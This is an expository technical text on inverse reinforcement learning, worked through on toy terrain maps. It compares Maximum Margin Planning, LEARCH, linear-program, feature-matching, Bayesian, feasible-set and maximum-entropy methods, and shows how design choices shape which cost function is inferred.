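Planners usually can't use negative costs. The robots in the 2006 experiments planned with A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to the goal. If roads had a negative weight, a robot could keep driving round a loop of road and lower its total cost with every lap, so there would be no lowest-cost route. A* also needs an estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost. Ratliff and colleagues therefore require strictly positive costs. If every cell costs at least 0.5, half the minimum number of cells left to cross is a safe estimate.

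The designer can impose this as a floor, meaning the lowest cost that any cell may have. With a floor of 0.5, the road weight stops at 0.5, because any increase would force the other weights up as well. The margins then require a grass weight of at least 2 and a water weight of at least 2.75, and the smallest vector takes exactly those values:

| Weights (road, grass, water) | Cost of E | Cost of A | Cost of B | Squared size |
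|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2, 2.75), chosen by MMP | 3 | 6 | 6 | 11.8 |
| (1, 3, 10), the true weights | 6 | 9 | 21 | 110 |

The true weights also meet both margins and the floor, so the demonstration does not rule them out. MMP rejects them only because their squared size is 110, compared with 11.8 for the weights it picks. Most of the 110 comes from the water weight, which is 10. MMP gives each terrain just enough cost to explain why the expert avoided it, and the expert's real aversion to water is much stronger than that.

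MMP's weights have the right signs and order, but on Map 1 the positive signs come from the floor, and water gets a higher weight than grass only because of how many cells each route happens to have. If B had crossed four water cells instead of two, and one road cell as before, its loss would be 5 and its margin would require only $4\,w_{\text{water}}\ge 5+2.5$. The water weight would then be 1.875, below grass, although the expert's true costs would not have changed.

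### Experts who are not consistent

Real demonstrations often contradict each other, and then no weights meet all the margins. MMP deals with this by adding a slack variable $\zeta_i$ for each demonstration $i$, which lets the weights miss that demonstration's margins at a price. Write $e_i$ for the expert's route on map $i$ and $r$ for any available route there. With $N$ demonstrations, the problem is the quadratic program

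$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\zeta_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot f_i(r)-w\cdot f_i(e_i)\ge L_i(r)-\zeta_i\;\text{ for all } i \text{ and } r.$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how strongly MMP penalises large weights relative to missed margins. Penalising large weights is called regularisation. All the demonstrations share one weight vector, even if they come from different maps with different starts and goals, and MMP was designed for such collections.

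At the solution, each slack variable is only as large as it has to be, so we can replace it with the largest shortfall. That gives the hinge form of the objective:

$$R(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w\cdot f_i(e_i)-\min_{r}\big[\,w\cdot f_i(r)-L_i(r)\,\big]\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Each bracket is zero when $w$ meets the margins for demonstration $i$, and otherwise grows in proportion to the worst shortfall. The brackets are convex in $w$ but can be flat at their minimum. On Map 1 the bracket is zero for the true weights, for (3, 300, 9) and for every other vector that meets the margins. Only the last term is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich note in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* that this term makes the whole objective strongly convex. For a fixed choice of features,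 loss, weight constraints and positive $\lambda$, the minimiser is therefore unique, but changing any of these can move it.

On Map 1 with a floor of 0.5, the weights stay at (0.5, 2, 2.75) for any penalty $\lambda$ up to about 0.49, because missing a margin would raise the objective more than smaller weights would lower it. With $\lambda=1$ the weights shrink to about (0.5, 1.04, 1.31). E then costs 3, only slightly less than the alternatives at about 3.12, so the planner still follows the expert. With $\lambda=2$ the weights shrink to about (0.5, 0.58, 0.62). A and B then cost 1.73 each, while E still costs 3, so the planner abandons the only route the expert demonstrated. Very strong regularisation pushes every weight to the floor, and the planner takes the route with the fewest cells.

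Slack also determines how much the learner can learn from an expert whose choices vary. Suppose the expert takes E nine times and A once. The nine demonstrations of E require E's cost to be lower than A's by 3, while the single demonstration of A requires A's cost to be lower than E's by 6, because E has six cells that A doesn't. With the penalty written above and a small $\lambda$, MMP returns (0.5, 2, 2.75), the same weights it would return if the expert had never taken A. It also returns these weights if the expert takes E only six times in ten. A Boltzmann-rational expert's choice frequencies would reveal how large the cost gap was, but MMP in this form doesn't use them.

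The 2006 paper also allows a squared slack penalty, which Ratliff and colleagues used in their experiments. With this penalty, a very small $\lambda$, and no correction for the length of each demonstration, the grass weight falls to 1.7 for an expert who takes E nine times in ten and to 0.8 for one who takes it six times in ten. At 0.8, A costs 2.4 and E costs 3, so the planner takes A, although the expert preferred E. A demonstration of A has the larger margin because E has more cells to count as mistakes, and squaring magnifies the difference.

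Ratliff and colleagues encountered another problem when people drew the example routes. People often stay farther from an obstacle than the planner would, so their route through uniform grass is longer than necessary. No positive grass cost can make the longer route cost less, so the algorithm can only reduce the shortfall by lowering the cost of grass. In one of their illustrations, a single route of this kind lowers that cost so much that the planner no longer reproduces a second, reasonable demonstration. Dividing each route's feature counts by their overall size before comparing them removes most of this effect. Without such a correction, a low grass weight may mean that the expert doesn't mind grass, or only that the expert drew an imprecise route across it.

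### The algorithm

A large map has far too many routes to write one inequality for each. For each demonstration, however, it is enough to check the route that minimises $w\cdot f(r)-L(r)$, since if that route meets its margin, all the others do too. Because the loss is a sum over steps, finding this route is an ordinary planning problem on a map with altered costs. Ratliff and colleagues also give a compact quadratic program whose size grows in proportion to the number of states and actions, but solving it is at least as hard as solving a whole decision process by linear programming. They prefer to run a fast planner many times, as follows:

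1. Compute the cost of every cell from the current weights.
2. Subtract each cell's loss from its cost, which makes cells off the expert's route cheaper.
3. Plan the cheapest route $r^*$ on the altered map.
4. Compare the feature counts of $r^*$ with those of the expert's route.
5. Lower the weight of features that the expert's route has more of, raise the weight of features that $r^*$ has more of, and shrink all the weights slightly towards zero.
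6. Project the result back onto the allowed set, for instance by raising any cost that has dropped below the floor.

For one demonstration and a linear slack penalty, steps 4 to 6 amount to

$$w\;\leftarrow\;P\big[\,w-\alpha\big(f(e)-f(r^*)+\lambda w\big)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $P$ is the projection. With several demonstrations, the algorithm averages the differences in counts.

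Subtracting the loss during training lowers the cost of every cell off the expert's route. The expert's route must still have the lowest cost, and once it does, it satisfies the full margin under the original costs. Suppose the current weights on Map 1 are (0.5, 2, 1). With 1 subtracted for each cell off E, the routes cost 3, 3 and −0.5, so the planner chooses B. E has five more road cells than B and two fewer water cells. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the update lowers the road weight to just below zero, raises the water weight to about 1.2 and lowers the grass weight from 2 to 1.998. The projection then returns the road weight to 0.5. Further rounds raise the water weight until B no longer costs less than E on the altered map.

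The altered map causes a problem if the designer also wants to use A* during training, because B's road cell costs $0.5-1=-0.5$ there and A* can't accept negative costs. A floor above the largest loss of any cell would avoid them, but it would also change the learned weights, so the choice of search algorithm can affect which cost function is inferred from the expert.

The procedure is a subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks. Ratliff and colleagues prove that with a constant step size it quickly approaches a region around the minimum, but the guaranteed radius of that region grows as $\lambda$ gets smaller. With steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, it converges to the minimum itself, but more slowly. A published weight vector may therefore be only close to the unique minimiser, and a reader would need the step sizes and stopping rule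 to know how close.

The algorithm never updates the weight of a feature that never differs between the expert's route and the planner's route. If the weights start at zero, as in the 2006 paper, that weight stays at zero, or at the floor if there is one. Map 1 has no sand, so a floor of 0.5 on every terrain's weight would leave sand at 0.5. A robot that later reached a beach would treat sand like road.

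### What sets the numbers

The scale of the learned weights comes from the loss and the floor. If we double both, every constraint doubles, and so does the answer, from (0.5, 2, 2.75) to (1, 4, 5.5). This is harmless, since no planner could tell the two apart. If we change only the loss or only the floor, the ratios change as well:

| Loss per cell off E | Floor | Weights (road, grass, water) | Rescaled so that road is 1 |
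|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (0.5, 2, 2.75) | (1, 4, 5.5) |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.5, 3, 4.25) | (1, 6, 8.5) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 3, 4) | (1, 3, 4) |
| 5 for water, 1 for other terrain | 0.5 | (0.5, 2, 6.75) | (1, 4, 13.5) |
| 0.2 for grass, 1 for other terrain | 0.5 | (0.5, 1.2, 2.75) | (1, 2.4, 5.5) |

The expert does the same thing in every row. With a uniform loss of $k$ per cell and a floor of $b$, the solution is $(b,\;k+2b,\;1.5k+2.5b)$. For any choice of $k$ and $b$, the ratio of water to grass lies between 1.25 and 1.5, but the true ratio is 3.33. To recover (1, 3, 10), a designer would need a floor of 1, a loss of 3 for A and a loss of 15 for B. Those losses are the true cost gaps, so the designer would already have to know the true costs to choose them.

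Designers might well choose losses like those in the last two rows of the table. Ratliff and colleagues suggest marking certain cells as poor choices by giving them a high loss, which forces a wide margin against any route through them. That is a sensible way to keep a robot out of water, but the resulting weight of 6.75 reflects the designer's instruction and shouldn't be read as a finding about the expert. The loss of 0.2 for grass could come from smoothing if the grassy route ran right beside the road. The grass weight would then drop from 2 to 1.2 because of where the grass lies on the map. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) also notes that the choice of loss directly affects MMP's performance, because the margin scales with it.

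A designer can also supply a prior belief about the weights by having MMP keep them close to a vector the designer considers plausible, instead of close to zero. If the designer centres the penalty on (1, 3, 8), MMP returns those weights, because they already meet both margins and their distance from the prior is zero. The demonstration can move the weights away from the prior only if the prior conflicts with it.

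The units of the features also affect which cost function is chosen, even when the route, the terrain and the expert stay the same. Suppose a map has one alternative to the expert's route, with one extra grass cell and one extra water cell, and the margin is 2. Leaving the floor aside, the condition is $w_{\text{grass}}+w_{\text{water}}\ge 2$, and the smallest solution gives each terrain a weight of 1. If the engineer instead records water in half-cells, the alternative has two extra half-cells, the condition becomes $w_{\text{grass}}+2\,w_{\text{half}}\ge 2$, and the smallest solution is 0.4 for grass and 0.8 for half a cell of water. A full cell of water then costs 1.6, four times as much as grass. If the engineer had recorded water in tenths of a cell, a full cell would cost a hundred times as much as grass.

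The penalty on squared weights makes the learned cost depend on the units of each feature. A feature recorded in fine units has large counts, so a small weight on it changes the cost a lot while adding little to the penalty. Ratliff and colleagues warn that a feature with ten times the range of another will probably dominate the learned cost. Map 1 with its floor is unaffected because each alternative contains only one terrain besides road, so each margin fixes one weight whatever the units. The units do matter on maps with dozens of overlapping features, such as slope, colour and vegetation density, and these features have no natural common unit.

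Abbeel and Ng's method shares this problem with MMP. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, show that its guarantee for imitation also assumes that the learner knows the right scale of the features. Two policies whose feature counts are 0.01 apart in one set of units can be far apart in another, so "close to the expert" has no fixed meaning. They tested Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method on small grid worlds, mixing the features with a random matrix while keeping the true reward a weighted sum of them. The average error in the learned policy rose from 0.047 to 0.070. These averages alone are weak evidence of harm, because the spread between runs on the original features was 0.148. Neu and Szepesvári concluded from the plotted learning curves that the method performs much worse on the mixed features, but the algebra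 is more convincing than the experiment.

### A new map

Map 2 has two routes from start to goal, one over six road cells and the other through a single water cell. The road route has a true cost of 6 and the water route 10, so the expert would take the road. Under the weights that MMP learned from Map 1, (0.5, 2, 2.75), the road route costs 3 and the water route 2.75, so the robot drives through the water.

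On Map 1, MMP found the unique solution to its problem and reproduced the expert's route exactly, so no error there explains its wrong decision on Map 2. The expert's route on Map 1 shows only that a cell of water costs at least 2.5 times as much as a cell of road, while the right decision on Map 2 depends on whether it costs more than 6 times as much. MMP's ratio of 5.5 and the true ratio of 10 both fit the demonstration, so no method could have determined from that route alone whether the ratio is above 6.

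The designer's choice of loss and floor determines which route the robot takes on Map 2. With a loss of 2 per cell and the same floor, the road still costs 3 but the water costs 4.25, so the robot correctly takes the road. With a loss of 1 and a floor of 1, the road costs 6 and the water costs 4, so it goes through the water. Two engineers could train on the same demonstration and get perfect imitation on Map 1, yet have their robots take different routes on Map 2. Testing on Map 1 could not reveal a mistake by either engineer.

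Adding a demonstration on Map 2 fixes the problem there. The expert takes the road and the water route has a loss of 1, so the new margin requires $w_{\text{water}}\ge 6\times0.5+1=4$. MMP then returns (0.5, 2, 4). The ratio of water to road rises from 5.5 to 8, which is closer to the truth but still only just enough to explain the routes seen so far. On a third map, where the choice is between nine road cells and one water cell, the robot would go through the water again.

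### What MMP guarantees

MMP's guarantees concern imitation, and the basic one takes only a few lines to prove. Let $r'$ be the route that the planner chooses under the learned weights, without any handicap. The planner chose it, so it costs no more than the expert's route $e$. The bracket in the hinge form uses the minimum over all routes, so putting in $r'$ can only make it smaller or leave it the same:

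$$w\cdot f(e)-\min_r\big[w\cdot f(r)-L(r)\big]\;\ge\;w\cdot f(e)-w\cdot f(r')+L(r')\;\ge\;L(r').$$

The bracket is therefore an upper bound on the loss of the route the robot will drive, so making the bracket small keeps the robot close to the expert's route, as measured by the designer's loss. The bound can be loose. With $\lambda=1$ on Map 1, the bracket is about 2.88 even though the planner still follows E and has a loss of zero.

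Ratliff and colleagues extend this to a sequence of $T$ planning problems, where the learner plans a route, sees the expert's and updates its weights each time. If the features are suitably bounded and the designer sets $\lambda$ well, the total loss is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{bracket}_t(w^*)\;+\;\|w^*\|\sqrt{T(1+\ln T)}$$

for any fixed weight vector $w^*$. The second term grows more slowly than $T$, so per problem it shrinks towards zero, and the learner eventually does about as well as the brackets of the best fixed weights allow. The bound doesn't grow with the size of the map, which depends on scaling the margin with the loss. They also bound the expected loss on new problems, provided those come from the same distribution as the training problems. That proviso excludes Map 2 if all the training was on Map 1. None of these results bounds the distance between the learned weights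 and the expert's.

Ratliff and colleagues say that MMP aims to mimic behaviour directly and is "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". They treat the decision process as a way to combine a robot's many small decisions into a sensible route, whether or not the expert is minimising anything. Nine years later, in *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) argues that nobody should expect to identify a teacher's reward correctly, both because many rewards fit the same behaviour and because teachers are not really optimal controllers for some simple decision process. He adds that methods like MMP can still give guarantees about how much of the teacher's reward, if one exists, the learner's behaviour earns.

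### LEARCH, a nonlinear successor

Linear MMP can only form weighted sums of the features it receives, and sometimes no weighted sum works well. In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues gave linear MMP blurred copies of a grey satellite image as features. It learned an almost uniform cost map and drove in straight lines. *Learning to Search* replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function, in a family of algorithms called LEARCH.

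LEARCH keeps the loss, the handicap and the comparison of routes, but it changes the logarithm of the cost instead of the cost. In each round it labels the cells on the planner's route +1 and the cells on the expert's route −1. It then fits an ordinary regression that predicts the label from the features, and adds a fraction of the prediction to the logarithm of the cost. The cost is the exponential of that logarithm, so it is always positive without a floor. The regression can be a neural network or a decision tree, in which case no single number gives the cost per unit of grass.

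The method also replaces the explicit penalty on squared weights with early stopping, since fewer rounds leave a simpler cost function. Working with logarithms favors a few very large costs and many small ones, which Ratliff and colleagues consider natural in robotics because some terrain is far worse than the rest. The simplest version fits a linear regression in each round, which removes the dependence on units because a linear regression makes the same predictions whether someone records water in cells or half-cells.

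On Map 1, this version starts with a cost of 1 for every terrain. If it adds half of each prediction to the logarithms, it needs three updates before E is cheapest on the altered map, and it stops at about (0.30, 1.65, 2.72). If it adds the whole prediction, it needs two updates and stops at about (0.18, 2.72, 2.72), where grass and water cost the same. With either step size, the robot would take the road on Map 2, as the expert would, because LEARCH favours a wider range of costs than linear MMP does. The expert's route on Map 1 provides no more information about Map 2 than before, and the ratio of water to grass now depends on the step size.

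## Other rules for picking a cost, and what they return

Linear MMP and LEARCH both learn from the expert's route on Map 1 and count the same departures from that route as loss, but they return different weights. Other methods combine the same demonstration with different preferences among cost functions, and their results differ even more.

### The widest gap, minus a penalty

Ng and Russell had already proposed a rule of this kind six years before MMP. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes its criteria for choosing a reward as "natural heuristics". The expert's action should beat the next-best action by as much as possible, and the rewards should be small. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the problem for rewards on states. In the notation used earlier for whole policies, it is

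$$\max_R\;\sum_s\Big[(P_\pi V)(s)-\max_{a\neq\pi(s)}(P_aV)(s)\Big]-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|,$$

where the expert's policy must be optimal and no reward may exceed a chosen bound in size. The bracket measures how much better the expert's action is than the runner-up in state $s$. The penalty uses absolute values where MMP uses squares, which tends to set many rewards to exactly zero. Everything is linear or can be made so, and a standard linear program solves it.

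Map 1 gives a version with a single decision, the choice of route at the start. If each terrain may cost between 0 and 10, the problem becomes

$$\max_{0\le w\le 10}\;\min\big(3w_{\text{grass}}-6w_{\text{road}},\;2w_{\text{water}}-5w_{\text{road}}\big)-\lambda\,(w_{\text{road}}+w_{\text{grass}}+w_{\text{water}}).$$

For any positive $\lambda$ below 1.2, the answer is (0, 6.67, 10), which gives roads zero cost. For any $\lambda$ above 1.2, it is (0, 0, 0), which gives everything zero cost.

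To see why the answer jumps, fix the size of the gap at $t$ and look for the smallest weights that produce it. A positive road weight narrows both gaps, so it should be 0. Grass must then cost $t/3$ and water $t/2$, a total of $5t/6$. The objective is therefore

$$t-\lambda\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}t \;=\; t\,\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{1.2}\Big).$$

This is a straight line in $t$. If it slopes upwards, the best $t$ is its maximum of 20, where water reaches its limit of 10. If it slopes downwards, the best $t$ is 0. The weights never shrink gradually as they do in MMP, whose squared penalty gets steeper as the weights grow. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a critical $\lambda$ always exists, and note that the bound on the rewards only sets their scale. So the 10 in (0, 6.67, 10) matches the true cost of water only because the upper limit was 10.

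They recommend searching for a $\lambda$ just below the critical value, to get the simplest nonzero reward. On Map 1 this does no harm as long as costs can't be negative. But if costs can range from −10 to 10, a small $\lambda$ gives (−10, 3.33, 10), while a $\lambda$ just below the critical value, now 5, gives (−10, 0, 0). A biologist would report that the animal likes roads with either setting, but would report that it dislikes water with the first and doesn't care about water with the second.

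The linear program also works badly when an expert's choices are inconsistent. If an expert alternated between E and A and the program had to make both optimal, E and A would need equal costs. The gap would then be zero, and the penalty would drive every weight to zero. Zhu and colleagues, who have behavioural experiments on animals in mind, split a recording of such behaviour into stretches with different subgoals and fit a separate reward to each. Someone has to decide where the stretches begin, though, and in their example the program is given the dividing points.

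*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes the two criteria as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution. The paper's own rule requires every gap to be at least 1 and picks the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values. On Map 1 without a floor, this rule returns (−0.2, 0, 0), while MMP returned (−0.52, 0, 0.21). Both alternatives have the same loss on that map, so the expert's dislike of water disappears only because the rule adds absolute values instead of squares.

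Their rule guarantees that, with enough samples to estimate the transition probabilities, the learned reward makes the expert's policy optimal in the real environment. The number of samples that suffices grows roughly as $n^2/\beta^2$ for $n$ states, where $\beta$ is the widest gap that a reward of total size 1 can put between the expert's actions and all others. If even the best reward leaves a tie, $\beta$ is zero and no finite sample is enough, because the smallest error in a transition probability could make another action look better than the expert's. The learned reward is not guaranteed to resemble the expert's own reward.

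A preference for zeros can help if the true reward is mostly zeros. In simulations, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the recovered rewards were much closer to the expert's when the sum of their absolute values was bounded, and attributed this to sparsity. On Map 1 every terrain has a positive cost, so the same preference is misleading there.

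### Matching feature counts

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses weights only to find a policy whose feature counts match the expert's, since equal counts mean equal costs under any weights. The expert who follows E nine times in ten and A once has average counts of (5.4, 0.3, 0), which give an average cost of 6.3 under the true weights and 35.4 under (1, 100, 3). A robot that mixes the two routes in the same proportions has the same average cost as the expert under both sets of weights.

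The algorithm finds such a robot by repeating a few steps:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is close to zero.
4. Otherwise plan the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

If the collection already contains A and B, step 2 on Map 1 returns (−0.93, 0, 0.37) when written as costs, which makes roads attractive, grass neutral and water mildly bad. MMP without a floor gives the same direction for the same reason.

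The weights depend on where the algorithm starts. Starting from B, it finds (−0.93, 0, 0.37). Starting from A, it finds (−0.89, 0.45, 0), where grass is bad and water is neutral. With either set of weights, the planner takes E, the counts match and the algorithm stops. If the first random policy is E, it already imitates the expert perfectly, so the algorithm stops without learning any weights.

The expert who sometimes takes A shows this more clearly. If we start from B, the first weights are about (−0.91, −0.06, 0.41), which make roads attractive, and the planner adds E. The second weights are about (0.22, −0.80, 0.55), which make grass attractive, and the planner adds A. Mixing E and A nine to one then reproduces the expert's counts exactly. The weights in each round only steer the planner toward a kind of route the collection still lacks, and neither set describes what the expert wants.

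Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly" and that its guarantees depend only on matching the expert's feature counts. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, not with the size of the map. With three features, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the total reward can reach 10. In that case, their formula gives about 2,900 demonstrations for coming within 1 of the expert's total with 95 per cent confidence.

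The method suits imitation but little else. The mixed robot repeats the expert's occasional detour through the grass because it can't distinguish a mistake from a preference. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could instead test the collected policies and pick an acceptable one. The choice would then depend on the designer's judgement about costs, which the demonstrations don't provide.

### A probability for every cost

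Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps all the candidates and gives each a probability. Ramachandran and Amir introduced it in 2007. Their method combines a prior distribution over rewards, which represents the researcher's initial beliefs, with evidence from the expert's actions. They intended it both for planning and for cases where the goal is to learn the reward itself.

Suppose the prior on Map 1 makes every cost between 0 and 10 equally likely for each terrain, independently, and the expert never errs. Seeing E rules out any weights that violate $w_{\text{grass}}\ge 2w_{\text{road}}$ or $w_{\text{water}}\ge 2.5w_{\text{road}}$ and leaves the rest equally likely. The remaining weights average (1.09, 6.09, 6.36). The probability that grass costs more than water is 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before the demonstration. A single learned vector would hide how little the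 demonstration changed that probability.

The average depends heavily on the prior. If the researcher thinks water might cost anything up to 100, and leaves the other limits at 10, the same demonstration gives an average of (1.63, 6.63, 52). Map 1 has no sand, so the demonstration doesn't change the probabilities the researcher assigned to sand's cost.

Unlike in many statistical problems, the prior may continue to affect the answer here however much data there is. Unlimited recordings of a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known noise parameter determine both cost gaps exactly, but the weights can still lie anywhere on a line. The average along that line is (0.5, 2, 8.75) with a prior from 0 to 10, and (2.5, 6, 13.75) with a prior from 0 to 20.

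Even a prior that looks neutral can favour some policies over others before anyone has observed the expert. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show this in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* for the uniform prior over a cube of rewards that Ramachandran and Amir proposed. The same happens on Map 1. With each cost uniform between 0 and 10, the prior probability that A has the lowest cost is 46 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for B and 15 per cent for E.

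Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that treat all policies equally, then take the centroid, or average, of the consistent rewards inside a bounded region. They give an explicit formula for it and an algorithm that estimates it from recordings alone. For planning, the average is the right summary of a distribution, and the reason is short. The expected cost of a route $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\cdot f(r)\big]=\mathbb{E}[w]\cdot f(r),$$

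so the route with the lowest expected cost is the cheapest route under the average weights. A planner doesn't have to consider the candidates one at a time.

But treating policies equally doesn't determine which costs to favour once the expert has acted. On Map 1 we could scale the prior up for all the weights that favour E and down for the others until each route had a probability of one third. After we saw E, the average would still be (1.09, 6.09, 6.36), because the scaling doesn't change the proportions among the weights that favour E. Those proportions depend on the shape of the bounded region, which the researcher has to choose.

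On Map 2, the robot must choose between six road cells and one water cell. Under the average costs (1.09, 6.09, 6.36), the road costs 6.55 and the water 6.36, so the robot goes through the water. Yet the probability that the road's true cost is lower is 50.5 per cent. A user who saw that probability would know to ask the expert.

Lazzati and Metelli also describe a more cautious rule, which minimises the worst possible loss over the consistent set. This rule too needs a bound on the rewards, because without one the worst loss is infinite. On Map 2, with costs between 0 and 10, the largest loss from taking the road is 14, when road costs 4 and water costs 10. The largest loss from taking the water is 10, when road costs 0 and water costs 10, so the cautious robot wades. If water could cost up to 100, the robot would take the road, so the route again depends on the researcher's upper limit.

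### Returning the whole set

Since 2021 Alberto Maria Metelli and co-workers have developed methods that estimate the whole consistent set, which they call the feasible set, without choosing one cost from it. On Map 1 these methods would return the two inequalities. This is the most faithful output for explanation, because it adds nothing to what the expert revealed, but a planner can't use it until someone adds a rule for choosing one cost.

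A learner with unlimited knowledge of the expert and the environment could determine the set exactly. Real learners have to estimate the transition probabilities and the expert's policy from samples, so the set's boundaries are uncertain. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) report in *Reward Compatibility* that when the number of states is small and finite, existing algorithms can estimate the set using a number of samples that grows at most as the square of the number of states. For large or continuous state spaces, which most driving and flying tasks have, they prove that no efficient method exists without further assumptions. The difficulty remains even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

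They therefore measure how far a reward is from belonging to the set, instead of asking only whether it belongs. The measure is the expert's shortfall under that reward, which in terms of costs is the cost of the expert's route minus the cost of the cheapest route. Under (1, 1.9, 10), E costs 6 and A costs 5.7, so the shortfall is 0.3. Under (1, 1, 1), it is 3. The feasible set excludes both vectors, although a slightly careless expert could easily have had the first. The learner receives a candidate reward and decides whether its shortfall is below a threshold.

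This question is cheaper to answer. When the learner can explore the environment, the number of samples grows as

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(S+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

up to logarithmic factors, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps, an error of at most $\epsilon$ in the shortfall and a probability $\delta$ of failure. Doubling a large number of states roughly quadruples the cost, and so does halving the error. If the transitions and rewards are linear in $d$ features, a similar formula holds with $H^5d^2$ in place of $H^3S^2A$ in the leading term, and the number of states drops out. That brings large problems within reach.

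All these samples improve the estimates of the environment and the expert, but they don't make the consistent set any smaller. A low shortfall is also weak evidence that a reward is the expert's own. The zero vector has a shortfall of 0, and dividing (1, 1, 1) by 100 reduces its shortfall from 3 to 0.03 without changing the planner's behavior. A threshold on the shortfall is therefore hard to interpret unless the candidates share a scale.

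Lazzati and colleagues also define the feasible set for an expert who is worse than optimal by an amount between two known limits. If the expert on Map 1 may be up to 3 worse than optimal, (1, 1, 1) joins the set, and the demonstration no longer shows even that the expert dislikes grass more than road. Allowing for human error makes the method more realistic but weakens its conclusions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also applies feasible sets to data from suboptimal demonstrators.

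### The answers side by side

The last two columns of this table apply each answer to a choice between a road and a single cell of water. The first of these columns uses Map 2, and in the second, the road is twice as long.

| Rule | Weights (road, grass, water) | 6 road cells or 1 water cell | 12 road cells or 1 water cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | (1, 3, 10) | road | water |
| MMP with a floor of 0.5 | (0.5, 2, 2.75) | water | water |
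| Linear program, costs 0 to 10, λ below 1.2 | (0, 6.67, 10) | road | road |
| The same, λ above 1.2 | (0, 0, 0) | tie | tie |
| Gaps of at least 1, smallest absolute weights | (−0.2, 0, 0) | road | road |
| Feature matching, with A and B collected | (−0.93, 0, 0.37) | road | road |
| Bayesian average, uniform prior from 0 to 10 | (1.09, 6.09, 6.36) | water | water |
| Feasible set | grass ≥ 2 × road, water ≥ 2.5 × road | undecided | undecided |

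None of the rules that return a single cost function makes the robot take the expert's route in both places. That would require a ratio of water cost to road cost between 6 and 12, and the demonstration only establishes that it is at least 2.5. A researcher who tested the rules only on Map 2 would conclude that the linear program transfers well and MMP badly, but a test on the longer road would lead to the opposite conclusion. The linear program gets Map 2 right because it makes roads free, so the robot would drive any distance to avoid one cell of water. With the two rules that give roads negative weights, the robot would even choose the longer of two roads.

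## Proofs about which further observations narrow the set

An expert who always takes the lowest-cost route reveals which routes cost less than others, but not by how much. An expert who sometimes takes a higher-cost route reveals more, because the frequency of those choices depends on the difference in cost. A learner can also observe the same expert in a different environment. Several theorems establish how far each kind of observation narrows the set of cost functions consistent with the expert's behavior, and all of them assume that the learner knows how the expert turns costs into choices.

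### From frequencies to equations

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Brian Ziebart and co-workers in 2008, uses frequencies. It starts from feature matching, but many policies can reproduce an expert's average feature counts, so the learner needs a reason to prefer one. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the general principle that the learner should choose the most uncertain of all the probability distributions that fit the data. Entropy measures this uncertainty. For routes $r$ with probabilities $p(r)$, it is $-\sum_r p(r)\log p(r)$, which is zero if the expert always takes the same route and largest if all routes are equally likely.

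To maximise entropy while matching the expert's counts, attach a multiplier $w_k$ to each feature $k$ and set the derivative with respect to each $p(r)$ to zero:

$$-\log p(r)-1-w\cdot f(r)-\text{constant}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad p(r)=\frac{e^{-w\cdot f(r)}}{\sum_{r'}e^{-w\cdot f(r')}}.$$

Each multiplier acts as the cost per unit of its feature, so a route's probability is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$. This is the Boltzmann-rational expert again, with the noise parameter $\beta$ set to 1.

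The principle selects one distribution over routes, but more than one weight vector can produce that distribution. If $r$, $g$ and $w$ are the costs of a road, grass and water cell, a noisy expert's route frequencies on Map 1 narrow the weights only to the line $g=1+2r$, $w=7.5+2.5r$, as the earlier calculation showed. All vectors on this line, including (1, 3, 10) and (0, 1, 7.5), produce the same distribution over the three routes and therefore the same entropy, so the principle cannot distinguish between them.

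Map 2 offers a choice between six road cells and one water cell. The expert takes the road by odds of $e^4$, about 55 to 1, so $w-6r=4$. Combining this equation with the line from Map 1 gives $3.5r=3.5$, and the only solution is (1, 3, 10). With a perfect expert, the same two maps would leave an entire cone of solutions.

This exact answer depends on knowing the noise level. If $\beta$ is unknown but the same on both maps, the three cost gaps become $3/\beta$, $15/\beta$ and $4/\beta$, and the solution is the true weights divided by $\beta$. The ratios between the weights are still correct, but their scale is undetermined again. If the expert is more careful on one map than on the other, the ratios are wrong too. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 on Map 2, perhaps because the water there looks deep, while the learner assumes it is 1 on both maps. The odds on Map 2 are then $e^8$, its equation becomes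 $w-6r=8$, and the learner infers the weights (−0.14, 0.71, 7.14), where the negative road weight implies that the expert enjoys roads.

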